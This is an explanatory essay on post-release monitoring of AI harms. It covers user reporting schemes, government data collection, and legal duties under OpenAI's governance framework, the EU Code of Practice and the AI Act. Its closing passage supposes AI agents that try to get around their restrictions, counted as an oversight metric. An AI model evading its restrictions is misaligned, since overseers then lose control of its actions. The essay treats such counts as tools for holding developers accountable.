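Users can report failures even if the developer shares nothing. In June 2025, Dai and colleagues proposed a scheme they call aggregated individual reporting, in which people who interact with an AI system, or are affected by it, report experiences they consider harmful. Whoever runs the scheme looks for patterns as reports accumulate and acts when a pattern meets a specified condition. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an independent body could run it. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they knew of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI.

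Dai and colleagues use VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination, as their model. Early in the COVID-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. The pooled reports later helped show that the raised risk appeared to be limited to younger men, which no single case could have revealed. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from looking at those complaints together.

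The best argument for such a scheme is that users notice things nobody thought to test, including harms that build up over weeks. Some of these things appear even in public posts. On one ChatGPT forum, posts about using the chatbot for therapy or companionship increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. An observer could have seen this almost as it happened. The posts aren't enough to establish how common such use was, or whether GPT-4o caused the increase.

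Like other complaints, these reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate for checking a forecast, because their number also depends on who chooses to report. Statistical methods can correct for some of these differences in reporting. For instance, a method for detecting lending discrimination can assume a limit on how much reporting rates differ between groups, but the reliability of its result depends on how accurate that assumption is.

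People can also flood a reporting scheme with false reports, or never hear about it. An independent scheme can't make a company act. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. Foundations also pay for many independent audits, and the projects often close when the funding ends.

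### Monitoring through governments

Governments can demand figures that non-profits can only request. Stein and colleagues made this case in 2024, before OpenAI had published any forecasts to check. They want governments to link three kinds of information: where companies build models into their products, how people use those products, and what harm follows. Readers of an incident report could then work out how common the harm is relative to use. For example, ten wrongful rejections by recruitment software would be a much higher rate among 1,000 applicants than among 10 million.

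They suggest starting with voluntary requests, which are quick and flexible but produce data mainly from companies on good terms with the government. Compulsory reporting is more complete, and they cite as a precedent a 2017 British law that lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer its surveys. But officials would have to know enough to ask for the right figures, and many would need to hire staff first.

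Stein and colleagues also set out the objections. Users expect privacy and type personal details into their prompts. Detailed records of misuse could teach others how to do it. Industry-funded monitoring can be poor, and commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety where governments have promised companies full confidentiality. Models with downloadable weights are even harder to monitor because people can run them on their own machines, where no company sees the traffic.

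The proposal is meant to measure harm, not score tests. A government that collected failure rates could do both if it also asked each developer to forecast its model's failure rate before release. Without those forecasts, the government would learn how often models fail but not whether developers had known they would.

### What the law requires after release

Existing laws already oblige large developers to keep watching a model after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. It commits OpenAI to four main tasks:

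- report incidents to the authorities when the law requires it, within the legal deadlines
- update its safety report on a model covered by the EU AI Act if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example after a serious incident
- decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating
- review the whole framework at least once a year

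None of these tasks includes comparing a forecast with an outcome. The six-monthly decision also has wide exceptions. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, which could often be true at its recent pace of releases.

The Code may come closest to requiring a comparison. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), it explicitly requires monitoring after release as part of risk analysis. The paper describes the purpose of such assessments as comparing real outcomes with earlier risk analyses and finding new risks. This is the right aim, but a developer could make the comparison in a paragraph of general judgement, without giving figures for either the predicted risks or the real outcomes.

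Stein and colleagues cite Article 72 of the AI Act, on monitoring and reporting metrics after a system reaches the market, and Article 73, on serious incidents. Both concern high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and not general-purpose models as such. In the United States, an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the law's own requirements, according to the wording quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, and could therefore approve a developer whose forecasts were consistently wrong.

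These rules also concern harms much rarer than those developers can forecast well. OpenAI's framework covers severe risks, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Hateful replies and invented tool results, which a developer can count within days, mostly fall outside the framework.

The two overlap where a severe risk has frequent warning signs. The framework covers loss of control, for example, and a developer can count how often its agents try to get around their restrictions. OpenAI also has to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might change that judgment. If a developer's reasons included a forecast of 5 such attempts per 100,000 sessions and it then measured 50, it would have good grounds to reopen the report. A developer that had given only a general assurance could more easily argue that nothing had changed.
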